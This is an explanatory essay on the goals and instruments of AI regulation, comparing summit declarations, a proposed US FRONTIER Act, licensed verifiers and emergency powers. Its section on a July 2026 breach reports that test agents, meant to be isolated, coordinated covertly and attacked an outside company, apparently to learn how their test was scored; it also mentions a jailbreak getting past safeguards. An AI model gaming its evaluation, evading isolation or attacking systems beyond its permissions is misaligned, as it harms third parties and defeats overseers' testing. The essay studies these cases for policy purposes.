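# Which Goals Should AI Regulation Pursue? Safety Testing, Public Access and Democratic Control

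## The goals, the instruments and how the debate arose

AI regulation is the set of laws, government orders and public programmes through which states influence how companies build artificial intelligence (AI) and how people use it. People call for regulation for different reasons, and they can mean quite different laws by it. Some researchers and officials fear that the most capable systems could help someone kill thousands of people. Others want more people to have the technology, want workers and towns to have a say in how it affects them, or object to the electricity and water it uses.

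Suppose a company has finished training a model more powerful than any before it and wants to release it next month. The government could test the model first, or delay or block its release. It could pay for computing power so that universities and small firms can work with the model too. It could also tax the company's profits or energy use, or let the people the model will affect vote on the terms of its release. None of these is obviously the correct response, because a test does nothing for a clerk who expects to lose her job to the model, and a tax does little to stop a terrorist from using it.

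The American government faced a choice of this kind in June 2026. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) recounts how the Commerce Department, citing risks to national security, used export controls to force Anthropic, a leading AI developer, to suspend access to its newest models. The White House reportedly also pressed Anthropic's competitor OpenAI to limit the release of its next model. Both restrictions ended within weeks, after informal negotiations. Ramzanali and Lenhart use "regulatory debt" to mean what builds up when a government relies on laws written for other purposes and other industries. They also cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who consider such "presidential regulation" less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute. It is also hard to evaluate, because outsiders can hardly tell whether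 a restriction achieved anything if it ends in a private bargain.

### Goals and instruments

A regulatory goal is the outcome legislators want from a rule. The instrument is the means they choose to achieve it, such as a test, a tax or a ban. People easily lose sight of this distinction because they tend to argue for or against instruments ("license the big models", "open the models up") without stating the goal.

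Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, an essay from Stanford University, list ten kinds of harm that people cite when they call for AI regulation. Much of the list falls under four goals:

- **Safety from catastrophe.** The standard fear is that an advanced system helps to design a bioweapon, or breaks into critical computer systems. Recent American bills and laws put the threshold for a "catastrophic risk" at roughly 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from one incident.
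- **Broad access.** A few large corporations may control the best systems and keep most of the economic gain.
- **Worker and community control.** AI may take over large parts of many jobs and make others worse. The goal here is power over the decision, which is more than protection from the harm: a union might accept automation on terms that it has negotiated itself.
- **Environmental protection.** Training and running large models takes a great deal of energy.

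The other harms on the list, among them bias, surveillance and plain inaccuracy, cut across these goals.

Guha and colleagues examine four instruments that dominate American proposals. Under a disclosure rule, a developer must publish information about a system, such as what data went into it or how well it performs. Under registration, the developer gives the information to a regulator instead, and some schemes also penalize anyone who uses an unregistered model. Licensing forbids an activity, such as developing or selling a certain type of model, until a public authority permits it. In an audit, an examiner checks whether the system complies with a law or standard.

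Liability law, by contrast, lets a company go ahead and makes it pay for any harm afterwards. Legislators then have to decide who pays, since the firm that built a model is often not the firm that used it. For hiring software, New York City makes the employer who uses it responsible for the audit.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so legislators often set the threshold by training compute, the total amount of calculation used to train a model. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and a developer who offers "open weights" lets anyone download them, run the model and alter it. Whether developers should release the weights of the strongest models is a separate dispute.

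Finally, preemption determines which level of government may use these instruments. When federal law preempts state and local rules on the same subject, those rules become unenforceable. Preemption can advance or hinder any of the goals, depending on what the federal law contains.

### Four meanings of "democratising AI"

Broad access and democratic control are easy to mix up because advocates of both speak of "democratising AI". In *Democratising AI*, Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) found that AI companies and others used the phrase with four different meanings.

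Democratising the *use* of AI means making it cheap and simple enough for a wide range of people, as Microsoft proposed when it set out to put AI into every application. Democratising *development* means letting more people build and change the systems. For example, more than 1,000 volunteers, with money from the French government, worked over a year to build BLOOM, a language model that works in 46 languages. Democratising *profits* means spreading the money through taxes, a basic income or a device such as the "Windfall Clause", in which a company binds itself in advance to give away a good part of its profits if they ever reach something like 1% of world economic output. Democratising *governance* means spreading influence over decisions about AI through legislation, public hearings, referendums or citizens' assemblies.

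Democratising the use of AI can conflict with democratising its governance, as with a program that discovers new drugs. Few people apart from pharmaceutical researchers would gain much from running it, and the same kind of program can also find poisons. In an experiment that Guha and colleagues cite, Fabio Urbina and others set a model to look for toxic molecules. In less than six hours it generated 40,000 that met their threshold, including the nerve agent VX. Democratising use would mean putting the program online for everyone. But if the public made the decision, it could reasonably choose to license a few laboratories to run it and then make the resulting medicines available to anyone who needs them. On Seger and colleagues' account, that outcome is democratic even though hardly anyone can use the program.

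Seger's shorter post *What Do We Mean When We Talk About “AI Democratisation”?* compares such a restriction with speed limits and controls on medicines, which democracies routinely impose. It also looks at the reverse case, Stability AI's release of its image generator Stable Diffusion for anyone to download. The company's chief executive, Emad Mostaque, explained that he trusted the community more than "a centralised, unelected entity". Yet a single company made the decision to release a tool that can produce faked and damaging pictures of real people. The release widened use and development, but it probably did nothing to make governance more democratic.

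Seger and colleagues conclude from this that governance "takes precedence". In their view, wide access is good when the people it affects want it, so the process for finding out what they want has to come first. This seems right as a point about the word "democratic", but it is less secure as a guide to policy, partly for reasons given in the paper itself. Participatory exercises mostly attract volunteers, whose conclusions have only a weak claim to represent everyone else's views. National parliaments decide for one country, but a model's effects cross borders. Access can also matter to a minority in a way that no majority vote captures, a point the paper does not develop. Someone who cannot afford a doctor has an interest in a chatbot that gives decent medical advice, whether or not most of her fellow citizens care.

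### Rules that miss their target, and goals that collide

Guha and colleagues borrow the term "alignment" from AI safety, where it means getting a system to do what people actually want, and apply it to regulators. They find two faults.

One is regulatory mismatch: a rule that does not fit the harm that prompted it. Their main example is the proposal to restrict large open language models so that nobody can use them to make a bioweapon. A determined attacker could use a smaller model, or one that a company sells as a closed service. The attacker would still need a laboratory and raw materials, which may be easier to police. They add that much of the information was on Wikipedia anyway, but that point was about the models of 2023, and we can infer little from it about those of 2026. They open with a comparison to the alarm over amateur synthetic biology around 2010, which came to very little,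 but one technology's harmless record is weak evidence about another. Neither weakness affects their underlying question, which is how much the restriction reduces the danger compared with other things the state could do for the same money and trouble.

Technical details can also conceal a mismatch between a rule and its goal. Some privacy rules call for "differential privacy", a method that adds carefully measured noise to data so that nobody can pick out an individual. The level of protection depends on two numbers that the engineer chooses. If these are large enough, the method gives practically no protection, but the company still complies with a rule that doesn't specify their values.

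The other fault is value conflict, in which even a rule that fits its purpose cannot fully satisfy every goal at once. To find out whether a system discriminates by race, an agency needs to know people's race, but privacy law requires it to collect as little personal data as possible. When American federal agencies had to assess whether their programmes treated groups equally, 21 of 25 reported that data problems hindered the assessment.

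Computing power shows how the two faults are connected. People who worry about emissions will want to tax energy-intensive computing, those who worry about an AI catastrophe will want to restrict access to it, and those who worry that only a few giants can afford to build models will want the state to subsidise it. Guha and colleagues use the example to illustrate mismatch, since restricting computing power is the wrong way to help new firms enter the market. But a government that holds all three goals, as most governments say they do, also faces a value conflict. Guha and colleagues also question the tax, because if carbon is the problem, a general carbon tax makes more sense than one on AI alone.

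Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, and Daniel Privitera, the founder of a Berlin policy centre, were more hopeful. In a 2023 essay for *TIME*, "How We Can Have AI Progress Without Sacrificing Safety or Democracy", they argued that governments can pursue progress, safety and democratic participation without giving up one to get another.

The two sides disagree less than they appear to, and both can be right. Bengio and Privitera make a claim about a whole programme of policy, while Guha and colleagues mostly discuss particular rules and expect conflicts to appear as a proposal becomes more concrete. A package of policies works for the drug-discovery program, where a licence serves safety, wide distribution of the medicines serves access, and the public decides about both. A package partly works for computing power, since a state can restrict the very largest training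 runs and still give university researchers, who have different needs, time on a public machine. The environmental goal is harder to reconcile with the others, because subsidised computing uses electricity like any other. So some pairs of goals are probably compatible and others are not, and one has to look at actual laws to find out which.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The declarations from the international AI summits show fairly well how governments' priorities have shifted.

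The first summit took place at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023. The UK government's text of *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 28 countries and the European Union, including the United States and China. The signatories were chiefly concerned with "frontier" models, meaning those that match or exceed the most advanced of the day, which they believed had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberate or not. They singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology, and said developers had a particularly strong responsibility for safety testing. The declaration also covers access, in passages on the digital divide and help for developing countries, but its closing agenda deals only with risk. A smaller group met on the second day to discuss testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries,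 not including China, and the EU, alongside companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

After a second summit in Seoul, the third, held in Paris in February 2025, had a different emphasis. The participants' statement (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025) sets out six priorities, including access to AI, avoiding market concentration, the future of work and sustainability. The participants also launched a platform for "public interest AI" and, for the first time at these summits, discussed AI's energy use. The statement still includes "safe, secure and trustworthy" among the qualities AI should have, and safety also appears in a short paragraph commending the work done at Bletchley and Seoul, but the statement does not use the words "frontier" or "catastrophic".

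Fifty-eight countries, the EU and the African Union Commission signed the declaration. The United States and the United Kingdom did not, and they gave different reasons. A British spokesperson quoted in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* said that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". The American vice president, JD Vance, told the summit that too much regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. The think tank CSIS reports in *France's AI Action Summit* that the American side also disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity and diversity. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, told the BBC that he found it hard to see what in the text the British government disagreed with. Downing Street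 denied that it was following Washington.

The February 2026 meeting in New Delhi focused on diffusion. In the declaration's section on "democratizing AI resources", the participants "take note" of a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, a voluntary and non-binding framework for access to the basic resources (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026). Seger and colleagues would call this the democratisation of use and development. The declaration omits what they call the democratisation of governance, which would give the people affected a say. It presents workers as people who need new skills, whereas the Paris statement had at least mentioned "social dialogue", the usual European term for talks between unions, employers and governments. On security, the participants recognised the importance of voluntary, industry-led measures. Energy efficiency has replaced environmental protection,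 and the declaration recommends it partly because cheaper systems would spread further.

This time the United States and Britain endorsed the text, as did China. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) counted 88 countries and organisations at the adoption; the ministry's list has since grown to 90 countries, the EU and a United Nations agricultural fund. Fortune's reporter found that the week produced much investment but few binding commitments. The text probably drew more signatures partly because it asked for so little, though the Paris and Bletchley texts were not binding either. Access to AI is also a more pressing matter for Ethiopia or Bolivia than the safety testing of models that American and Chinese companies build.

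### The American argument in 2026

In the United States, different groups support the same goals. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* reports that 46% of the public had a negative impression of AI and 26% a positive one, and that critics object to AI for different reasons. Protesters who marched in San Francisco in March 2026 mostly feared that AI would seize control and kill people. Unions want to protect jobs, child-safety groups worry about chatbots and teenagers, and residents near planned data centres complain about water, a complaint that some safety advocates think is greatly exaggerated. Some of the other critics dismiss talk of extinction as industry hype.

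The conflict can arise even within one politician's programme. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed in March to halt the construction of data centres until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation, and in June to give the federal government a 50% stake in AI companies, with some of the proceeds going to the public. Perticone, in *Bernie Sanders Has His Eye on AI*, objects that the halt would reduce the value of the government's shares, and reports that Sanders seemed stumped when he asked him about it. The objection is fair, but because the halt was to be temporary, a government could impose it first and collect dividends later, if it were willing to accept smaller ones.

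In November, after the midterm elections, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders complained in *A Three-Point Plan for AI Regulation* (2026) that the Democrats still had no compelling plan for AI, although the industry and its supporters had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the campaign. Most of the ideas proposed by then came from people concerned with AI safety. Ramzanali and Lenhart mention mandatory testing before release, support for independent evaluation, and a proposal that summer by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for a self-regulatory body like the one that oversees American stockbrokers. They grant that rules for a few frontier companies may be necessary, but expect such rules to leave market concentration and corporate surveillance much as they are.

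## Testing, audits and disclosure for frontier models

Most American safety proposals of 2026 called for some mix of testing, outside checks and publication, which leaves open who tests what and who sees the results. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had to answer those questions in detail for the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which they introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026.

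The bill is not law. The House referred it to two committees the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a floor vote was possible in December. Trahan published a summary of a revised version on 19 November. Ten days later she had not released the text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), so only the July version can be examined clause by clause.

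### Which developers the bill covers

The bill defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Later training counts towards the total, so a developer cannot avoid the threshold by splitting the work into stages. A company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts a training run of that size. Two higher tiers depend on revenue and AI spending over the preceding 36 months, including those of affiliated companies.

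| Tier | Revenue | AI spending | Main duties added at this tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | any | any | Publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents |
| Large | over $50 million | at least $1 billion | Publish a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; register; send the government regular summaries of risks from internal use |
| Very large | over $5 billion | at least $10 billion | Hire a licensed verifier for continuing assessment |

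Suppose three companies have each trained a model above the threshold. Alder sells a popular chatbot. It has taken in $30 billion over three years and spent $40 billion on AI, so it is a very large developer. Birch sells a model to hospitals. It has taken in $600 million and spent $2 billion, so it is a large developer. Cedar has spent $12 billion of its investors' money but earned only $30 million, because it does not intend to sell much until it has built something far stronger.

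Although Cedar spends six times as much as Birch, it falls in the bottom tier because a developer must pass both the revenue test and the spending test to move up. It has even fewer duties than the table suggests, because a model report is due only when a developer "deploys" a model, that is, makes it available to outsiders. Cedar owes no report while it keeps the model to itself. It would still have to report serious incidents, and the Commerce Secretary could issue an emergency order against it.

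This looks like a drafting mistake. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, co-sponsor Scott Franklin says the thresholds are meant to spare startups. But a company that has spent $1 billion on AI is hardly the kind of startup he means, so the spending test alone could spare startups.

A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would review the computing threshold at least every two years, but the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office confirms that the official could only raise it. This is another weakness, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. If a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold, turned out to be dangerous, Congress would have to amend the law to cover it.

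### What developers test, publish and report

The bill requires each large developer to write its own "frontier AI framework" and does not itself list any tests. The framework must explain which abilities the developer would consider dangerous, how it looks for them, and how the results affect its decision to release a model or use it internally. It must also cover the security of the weights and the response to incidents. The Under Secretary sets minimum requirements by regulation.

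Birch, for example, might decide that a model is too dangerous to release without extra safeguards if the model substantially helps a person with some biology training produce a known pathogen. To test this, it could give a group of biology graduates a set of planning problems and access to the model, give a comparable group the same problems with only a search engine, and have specialists mark the answers without knowing which group wrote them. Birch would choose the problems, the size of the groups and the difference in marks that counts as "substantial". Each choice affects the result, and a developer in a hurry has some reason to choose leniently.

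When Birch releases the model, it must publish the assessments and their results, the model's intended uses and restrictions, and how much outsiders took part. The Under Secretary gets the full version, but in the public one Birch may redact trade secrets, anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and its "risk-prevention mechanisms". The last exception is generous, since outside researchers would mostly want to know how those mechanisms work.

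The bill has a separate procedure for serious incidents, which it defines as theft of a model's weights, loss of control of a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it occurred. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours.

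The reports would be confidential. State attorneys general could sign up to receive them, but the public would have to rely on an annual report to Congress, starting in 2028, containing only anonymised and aggregated information. This conflicts with one of the arguments for the bill. Erin Houchin, another co-sponsor, said in the announcement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office that an AI system's recent escape from its test environment was the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors", but the bill as introduced would largely allow that. There are good reasons to keep a security hole secret until someone has fixed it, but they don't justify keeping the company anonymous permanently.

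### Auditors and licensed verifiers

A large developer's annual audit checks whether the company did what its framework promised. Birch passes the audit if it ran the pathogen test it promised, even if the problems were far too easy. Very large developers also need an independent verification organisation, a private body that the Under Secretary licenses, to judge whether the framework is good enough.

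To get a licence, the organisation submits a plan describing its methods, its staff's qualifications and how it will keep up with the technology. It must also show that it is independent of the AI industry. Alder would then hire a licensed organisation as its verifier and give it access to staff, systems and unredacted records. The verifier reports at least every six months and sends each report to Alder and the Under Secretary at the same time, so Alder cannot negotiate over a draft that the government hasn't seen. Alder has 14 days to answer the recommendations, and the verifier has another seven days to give an opinion on whether the answer is adequate. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

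However, Alder does not need the verifier's approval to release a model. Under the U.S. House bill, a very large developer could be fined up to $1 million a day for refusing access, ignoring a report or misrepresenting its response, but not for having safeguards that the verifier finds inadequate. Regulations might change this, because the Under Secretary must define the "circumstances mandating corrective action", but it is unclear whether that phrase refers to developers or verifiers. As the bill stands, a bad report is a warning to the government, which can act if the danger is imminent.

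The duty to hire a verifier would also take effect slowly. The Under Secretary has 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the duty begins a year after the first suitable organisation gets its licence. If Congress had passed the bill in January 2027, Alder might not have needed a verifier until the middle of 2028.

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made an earlier proposal for licensed private regulators in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They argued that governments lack the expertise to write detailed technical rules for AI, while self-regulation leaves companies answerable to nobody. Under their proposal, the government would set the outcome it wants and license private regulators. Companies would have to hire one of these regulators, which would compete to find better and cheaper ways of achieving the outcome.

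This requires a government that can tell a good regulator from a lenient one. In some industries it can count accidents. With catastrophic risks, a careless verifier may have a clean record for years because a catastrophe is unlikely in any given year. The bill partly addresses this by requiring the Under Secretary to revoke a licence if the models that an organisation has verified fall short of the standard, unless the organisation identified the problem and the developer ignored its advice. But to apply that rule before a disaster, the Under Secretary's staff would have to assess the models themselves, and the scheme exists largely because governments find that hard.

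### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

Under the standard for verifiers, safeguards are acceptable if they ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. The natural way to apply this standard is to multiply the size of each benefit and harm by its probability, then compare total benefits with total harms.

Suppose Alder's next model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of contributing to a pandemic that kills a million people, an expected loss of 1,000 lives. Alder forecasts that the model will save 5,000 lives by speeding up medical research, so the model passes. Even if a cheap safeguard would cut the risk to 1 in 10,000, the test does not require Alder to add it, because the benefits already outweigh the risk. British workplace law requires employers to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable. Under such a rule,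 Alder would have to add the safeguard.

The result also depends heavily on the forecast of benefits. If Alder claimed that its model would save 50,000 lives, the model could pass with an almost 5% chance of the same pandemic. Companies that expect AI to cure most diseases or double economic growth will easily produce figures this large, and some may sincerely believe them. It is also unclear what the benefits should be compared with. If a competitor's safer model could do the same medical research, Alder's model would save far fewer than 5,000 additional lives.

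Under the bill, the verifier would be mostly responsible for weighing the benefits, using methods that the Under Secretary approved when granting the licence. Verifiers will presumably be good at testing models for dangerous abilities, but the licensing requirements don't cover forecasting medical progress or economic growth. The company will have the most information about both and the strongest interest in a high estimate.

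The question is also partly political. Medicines regulators weigh benefits against risks too, but the patient who risks side effects is usually the one who hopes to get better, and she can refuse the drug. A pandemic could kill people who had never used Alder's model. Some people might accept a 1 in 1,000 risk for faster medical progress and others wouldn't, and expertise in AI can't determine which of them is right.

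The Under Secretary could take much of this decision away from the verifiers without an amendment, because the bill already lets the official set minimum requirements for assessments. Federal agencies must publish such rules in draft and consider public comments. The rules could specify which benefits count, what to compare them with, and how large a risk is unacceptable whatever the benefits. The verifiers would then only have to estimate the risk. Companies tend to send longer and better-funded comments than anyone else, so this process would be a modest form of what Seger and colleagues call the democratisation of governance. It would at least produce a public decision by an official whom Congress can question.

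### State and European rules

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is plainly the model for much of the federal bill. The two have the same computing threshold and nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk. Under SB 53, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it, and must send the state regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. They have 15 days to report a critical incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. SB 53 does not require an outside audit, but developers must describe how they use outside assessors.

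New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles SB 53 but allows only 72 hours for reporting incidents. The Illinois legislature had also passed SB 315 by the time Reps. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a discussion draft in June, according to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Trahan's office lists all three state laws as targets of the July bill's preemption clause.

Utah nearly joined them with HB 286, a bill by Republican state representative Doug Fiefia. *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that the bill had the same 10^26 threshold, a top tier at $500 million in annual revenue and a 15-day limit for reporting incidents. It would also have required child protection plans from developers of popular chatbots. A House committee passed it without dissent, but it died in the state Senate after the White House said it was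 "categorically opposed". *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Fiefia intends to reintroduce it.

The European Union's AI Act covers more models and relies more on public officials. All providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers of these models must also run tests that include simulated attacks, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

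These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Act's timetable gave the European Commission the power to fine providers from August 2026, by up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's AI Office can demand information and evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, rather than rely on an equivalent of the licensed verifier. This avoids the problem of companies paying their own examiners, but the AI Office has to compete with those companies for people who know how to examine a frontier model.

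### A breach during testing

All these regimes grew out of the worry that a company would release a dangerous model, but in July 2026 OpenAI caused a great deal of damage with an unreleased model.

OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into computer systems. According to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), a large group of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, probably attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face is a real company that hosts open AI models and had nothing to do with the test. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had supposedly isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. Around 700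 joined the attack. METR concluded that their main purpose seemed to be to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

That last finding is a problem for regulation based on testing. If agents will break into another company to find out how a test is scored, neither the developer nor an auditor who reads about the test afterwards can take a good score at face value. Nat Purser, of an institute that supports compulsory audits, said in AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) that oversight is getting harder as models become more powerful, because it is "harder to understand why they're doing what they're doing". This is an argument for having an outsider watch the test, with access to the logs.

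The breach also exposes gaps in the laws. A duty that begins at release would not have applied. The European duties bind companies that place a model on the market, and do not cover most purely internal use. A rival American bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, has an even larger gap, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out. The bill's sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, but it covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents that occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". (Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave.) It would probably not have covered the breach, because the model was unreleased and the attack began in a test.

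One reason for the exemption is that red-teaming is meant to provoke bad behaviour, and a company might test less if it had to notify the government every time it succeeded. But lawmakers could easily narrow the exemption to what happens inside the test environment and require a report as soon as an agent reaches a system outside it.

The FRONTIER Act does better here because it counts "loss of control" as a critical incident whether or not the developer was running a test, and it requires a very large developer's verifier to consider risks from internal use as well as from release. But the bill does not define internal use, so a developer might argue that the term excludes training and testing. Trahan's revision would go further, adding more incident reporting and audits of work in which AI systems help to build their successors, according to a summary of Politico's reporting in *November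 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

Faster reporting alone would have made little difference in July. The attack ended on the 13th and Hugging Face announced it on the 16th, but OpenAI did not find out until the 20th that its own agents were probably responsible. It disclosed this about a day later, well within the bill's 72 hours. The danger lay in the week before, when OpenAI had not noticed that hundreds of its agents had attacked another company. The bill makes "risk-monitoring" part of the assessment, so a verifier who examined OpenAI's monitoring before the attack might have found the weakness.

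### Auditors who depend on their clients

A developer chooses and pays its verifier. There are only a handful of very large developers, so a verifier that loses one client might lose a quarter of its income, and everyone involved will know this. Even without a bribe, an examiner may find it a little easier to decide that a weakness isn't "material".

The bill tries to address this problem, but none of its safeguards changes who picks the verifier. For the annual audit, it prohibits financial interests between auditor and developer, and payments that depend on the result. For verifiers, it leaves the details to regulations on conflicts of interest and sources of funding. The Under Secretary can order extra assessments to check a verifier's findings, and Congress's auditors would report every year on whether the verifiers are independent.

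There is good evidence that it matters who chooses and pays the auditors. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Plants normally hired their own pollution auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of the readings taken again. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report an illegal reading as legal, and the plants reduced their pollution.

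Repeat checks would probably work less well for AI, because the chance that a model will help to start a pandemic is harder to measure than a smokestack's emissions, and a second examiner who disagrees with the first may be the one who is mistaken. Random assignment and a central fund do not depend on accurate measurement, though. The FRONTIER Act already has the Under Secretary collect fees from large developers to pay for registration, so collecting the verifiers' pay in the same way would be a small change. Developers might object to opening their most valuable secrets to an organisation they had not chosen, but the bill already requires every verifier to hold a licence and follow confidentiality rules.

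The immunity clause makes a verifier's independence more important. If a catastrophe occurs, nobody can sue a licensed verifier unless its wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury, and a verifier that followed the rules is protected by definition. Without some protection, few organisations would take on the work, because one lawsuit could bankrupt them. But a verifier shielded from lawsuits has only its licence and reputation to lose if it gives in to pressure from its client.

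### Voluntary measures as a shield

Some critics worry that safety measures help companies avoid regulation. A company that publishes a framework and invites auditors can tell legislators that it has the problem under control. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed an accord with President Trump. AP reports that it consists largely of voluntary steps such as internal and external audits. Trump has encouraged the industry's "self-policing", but Senator Elizabeth Warren concluded from a scandal at the chipmaker Nvidia that technology executives cannot be trusted to police themselves.

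A law that merely requires companies to follow policies they wrote themselves can have the same effect. The California congressman Sam Liccardo told Saxena that both the large developers and safety advocates already support disclosure and outside audits. This support may mean that the rules are sensible, or that complying with them costs developers little.

The reply is that voluntary practice often has to come before legal requirements. Companies were writing safety frameworks before any law required them, and California legislators could hardly have made the frameworks compulsory without existing examples. Disclosure rules also have enough force to provoke opposition. The White House opposed Utah's bill as "unfixable", even though it included no verifiers or compulsory audit.

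The accord's main weakness is that it doesn't bind a company that would prefer not to comply. Under the FRONTIER Act, Birch could not ignore its framework, but it could rewrite it if it published a justification within 30 days. Minimum requirements would limit how far Birch could weaken the framework, but the U.S. House of Representatives' bill leaves most of their content to an Under Secretary whom the Commerce Secretary appoints. An administration that believed in self-policing could set the requirements very low.

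## Licences and government power to stop a model

A verifier's warning protects people only if someone has the power to act on it. Licensing requires developers to get permission in advance. An emergency order suspends or restricts a model that was previously lawful, usually for a limited time. A ban makes a type of model illegal regardless of the safeguards its developer adds.

Suppose that Alder, the very large developer with a popular chatbot, releases a new model in March, and 100 million people use it for harmless work. In April, Alder's verifier discovers that a short piece of text gets past the safeguards, after which the model will guide someone with little training through producing a known pathogen. The verifier estimates a 1 in 50 chance that someone will use the model this way to kill more than 50 people within a year.

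Three American proposals from 2026 would treat this model differently. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend it. A draft bill by Anthropic, which leaked in the autumn, would require the Commerce Department to ask a judge. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban the most capable systems. The table compares these proposals with a general licensing scheme.

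| Power | Who decides | What they must find | How long it lasts | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | A regulator | The developer has shown that the model is safe enough | The model stays off the market until the regulator approves it | Usually to a court, while the developer waits |
| FRONTIER Act, provisional order | Commerce Secretary | A preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk | Up to 45 days | A hearing in the department; no court, except on constitutional claims |
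| FRONTIER Act, final order | Commerce Secretary | The same risk, in a written finding with facts and reasons | 90 days, renewable | Federal court in Washington, D.C. |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at the department's request | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Presumably as long as the judge orders | Presumably a higher court |
| Sanders–Casar ban | Congress, in advance | The system fits the definition of superintelligence | Permanently | Presumably a defence in court |

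### Permission before release

Markus Anderljung and co-authors made the best-known case for licensing in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They argued that frontier models differ from most products because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse after release, and the abilities soon spread to other people. All three are reasons to check a model early. The paper called for safety standards and reporting rules that would show regulators what developers were doing. It treated licensing as one possible way to enforce the standards, alongside ordinary powers to punish violations.

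Under a licensing requirement, the developer bears the burden of uncertainty, so Alder has to wait if nobody knows whether its model is safe. If the government relies on emergency orders instead, the model stays available until officials have some evidence against it.

But a licence would have helped in Alder's case only if the regulator had found the bypass before March, which it might not have done. Anthropic reported that government agencies, private organisations and its own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards of its model Fable 5 before release. Someone still found a narrow way around them within days. The company suspects that no developer can currently make a model perfectly resistant. If it is right, a regulator that required perfect resistance could not license any model. The regulator would need a rule about how much risk to accept, and the power to withdraw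 a licence when new evidence appeared.

### The suspension of June 2026

The White House began with a voluntary review. It postponed a signing ceremony on 21 May over concerns that its planned order could make American companies less competitive. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* reports that the final version cut the government's review period from 90 days to 30. Trump signed it on 2 June. The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) explains that the order let companies choose whether to give the government access to certain frontier models up to 30 days before release. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) adds that agencies were to prioritise the cybersecurity risks of advanced AI.

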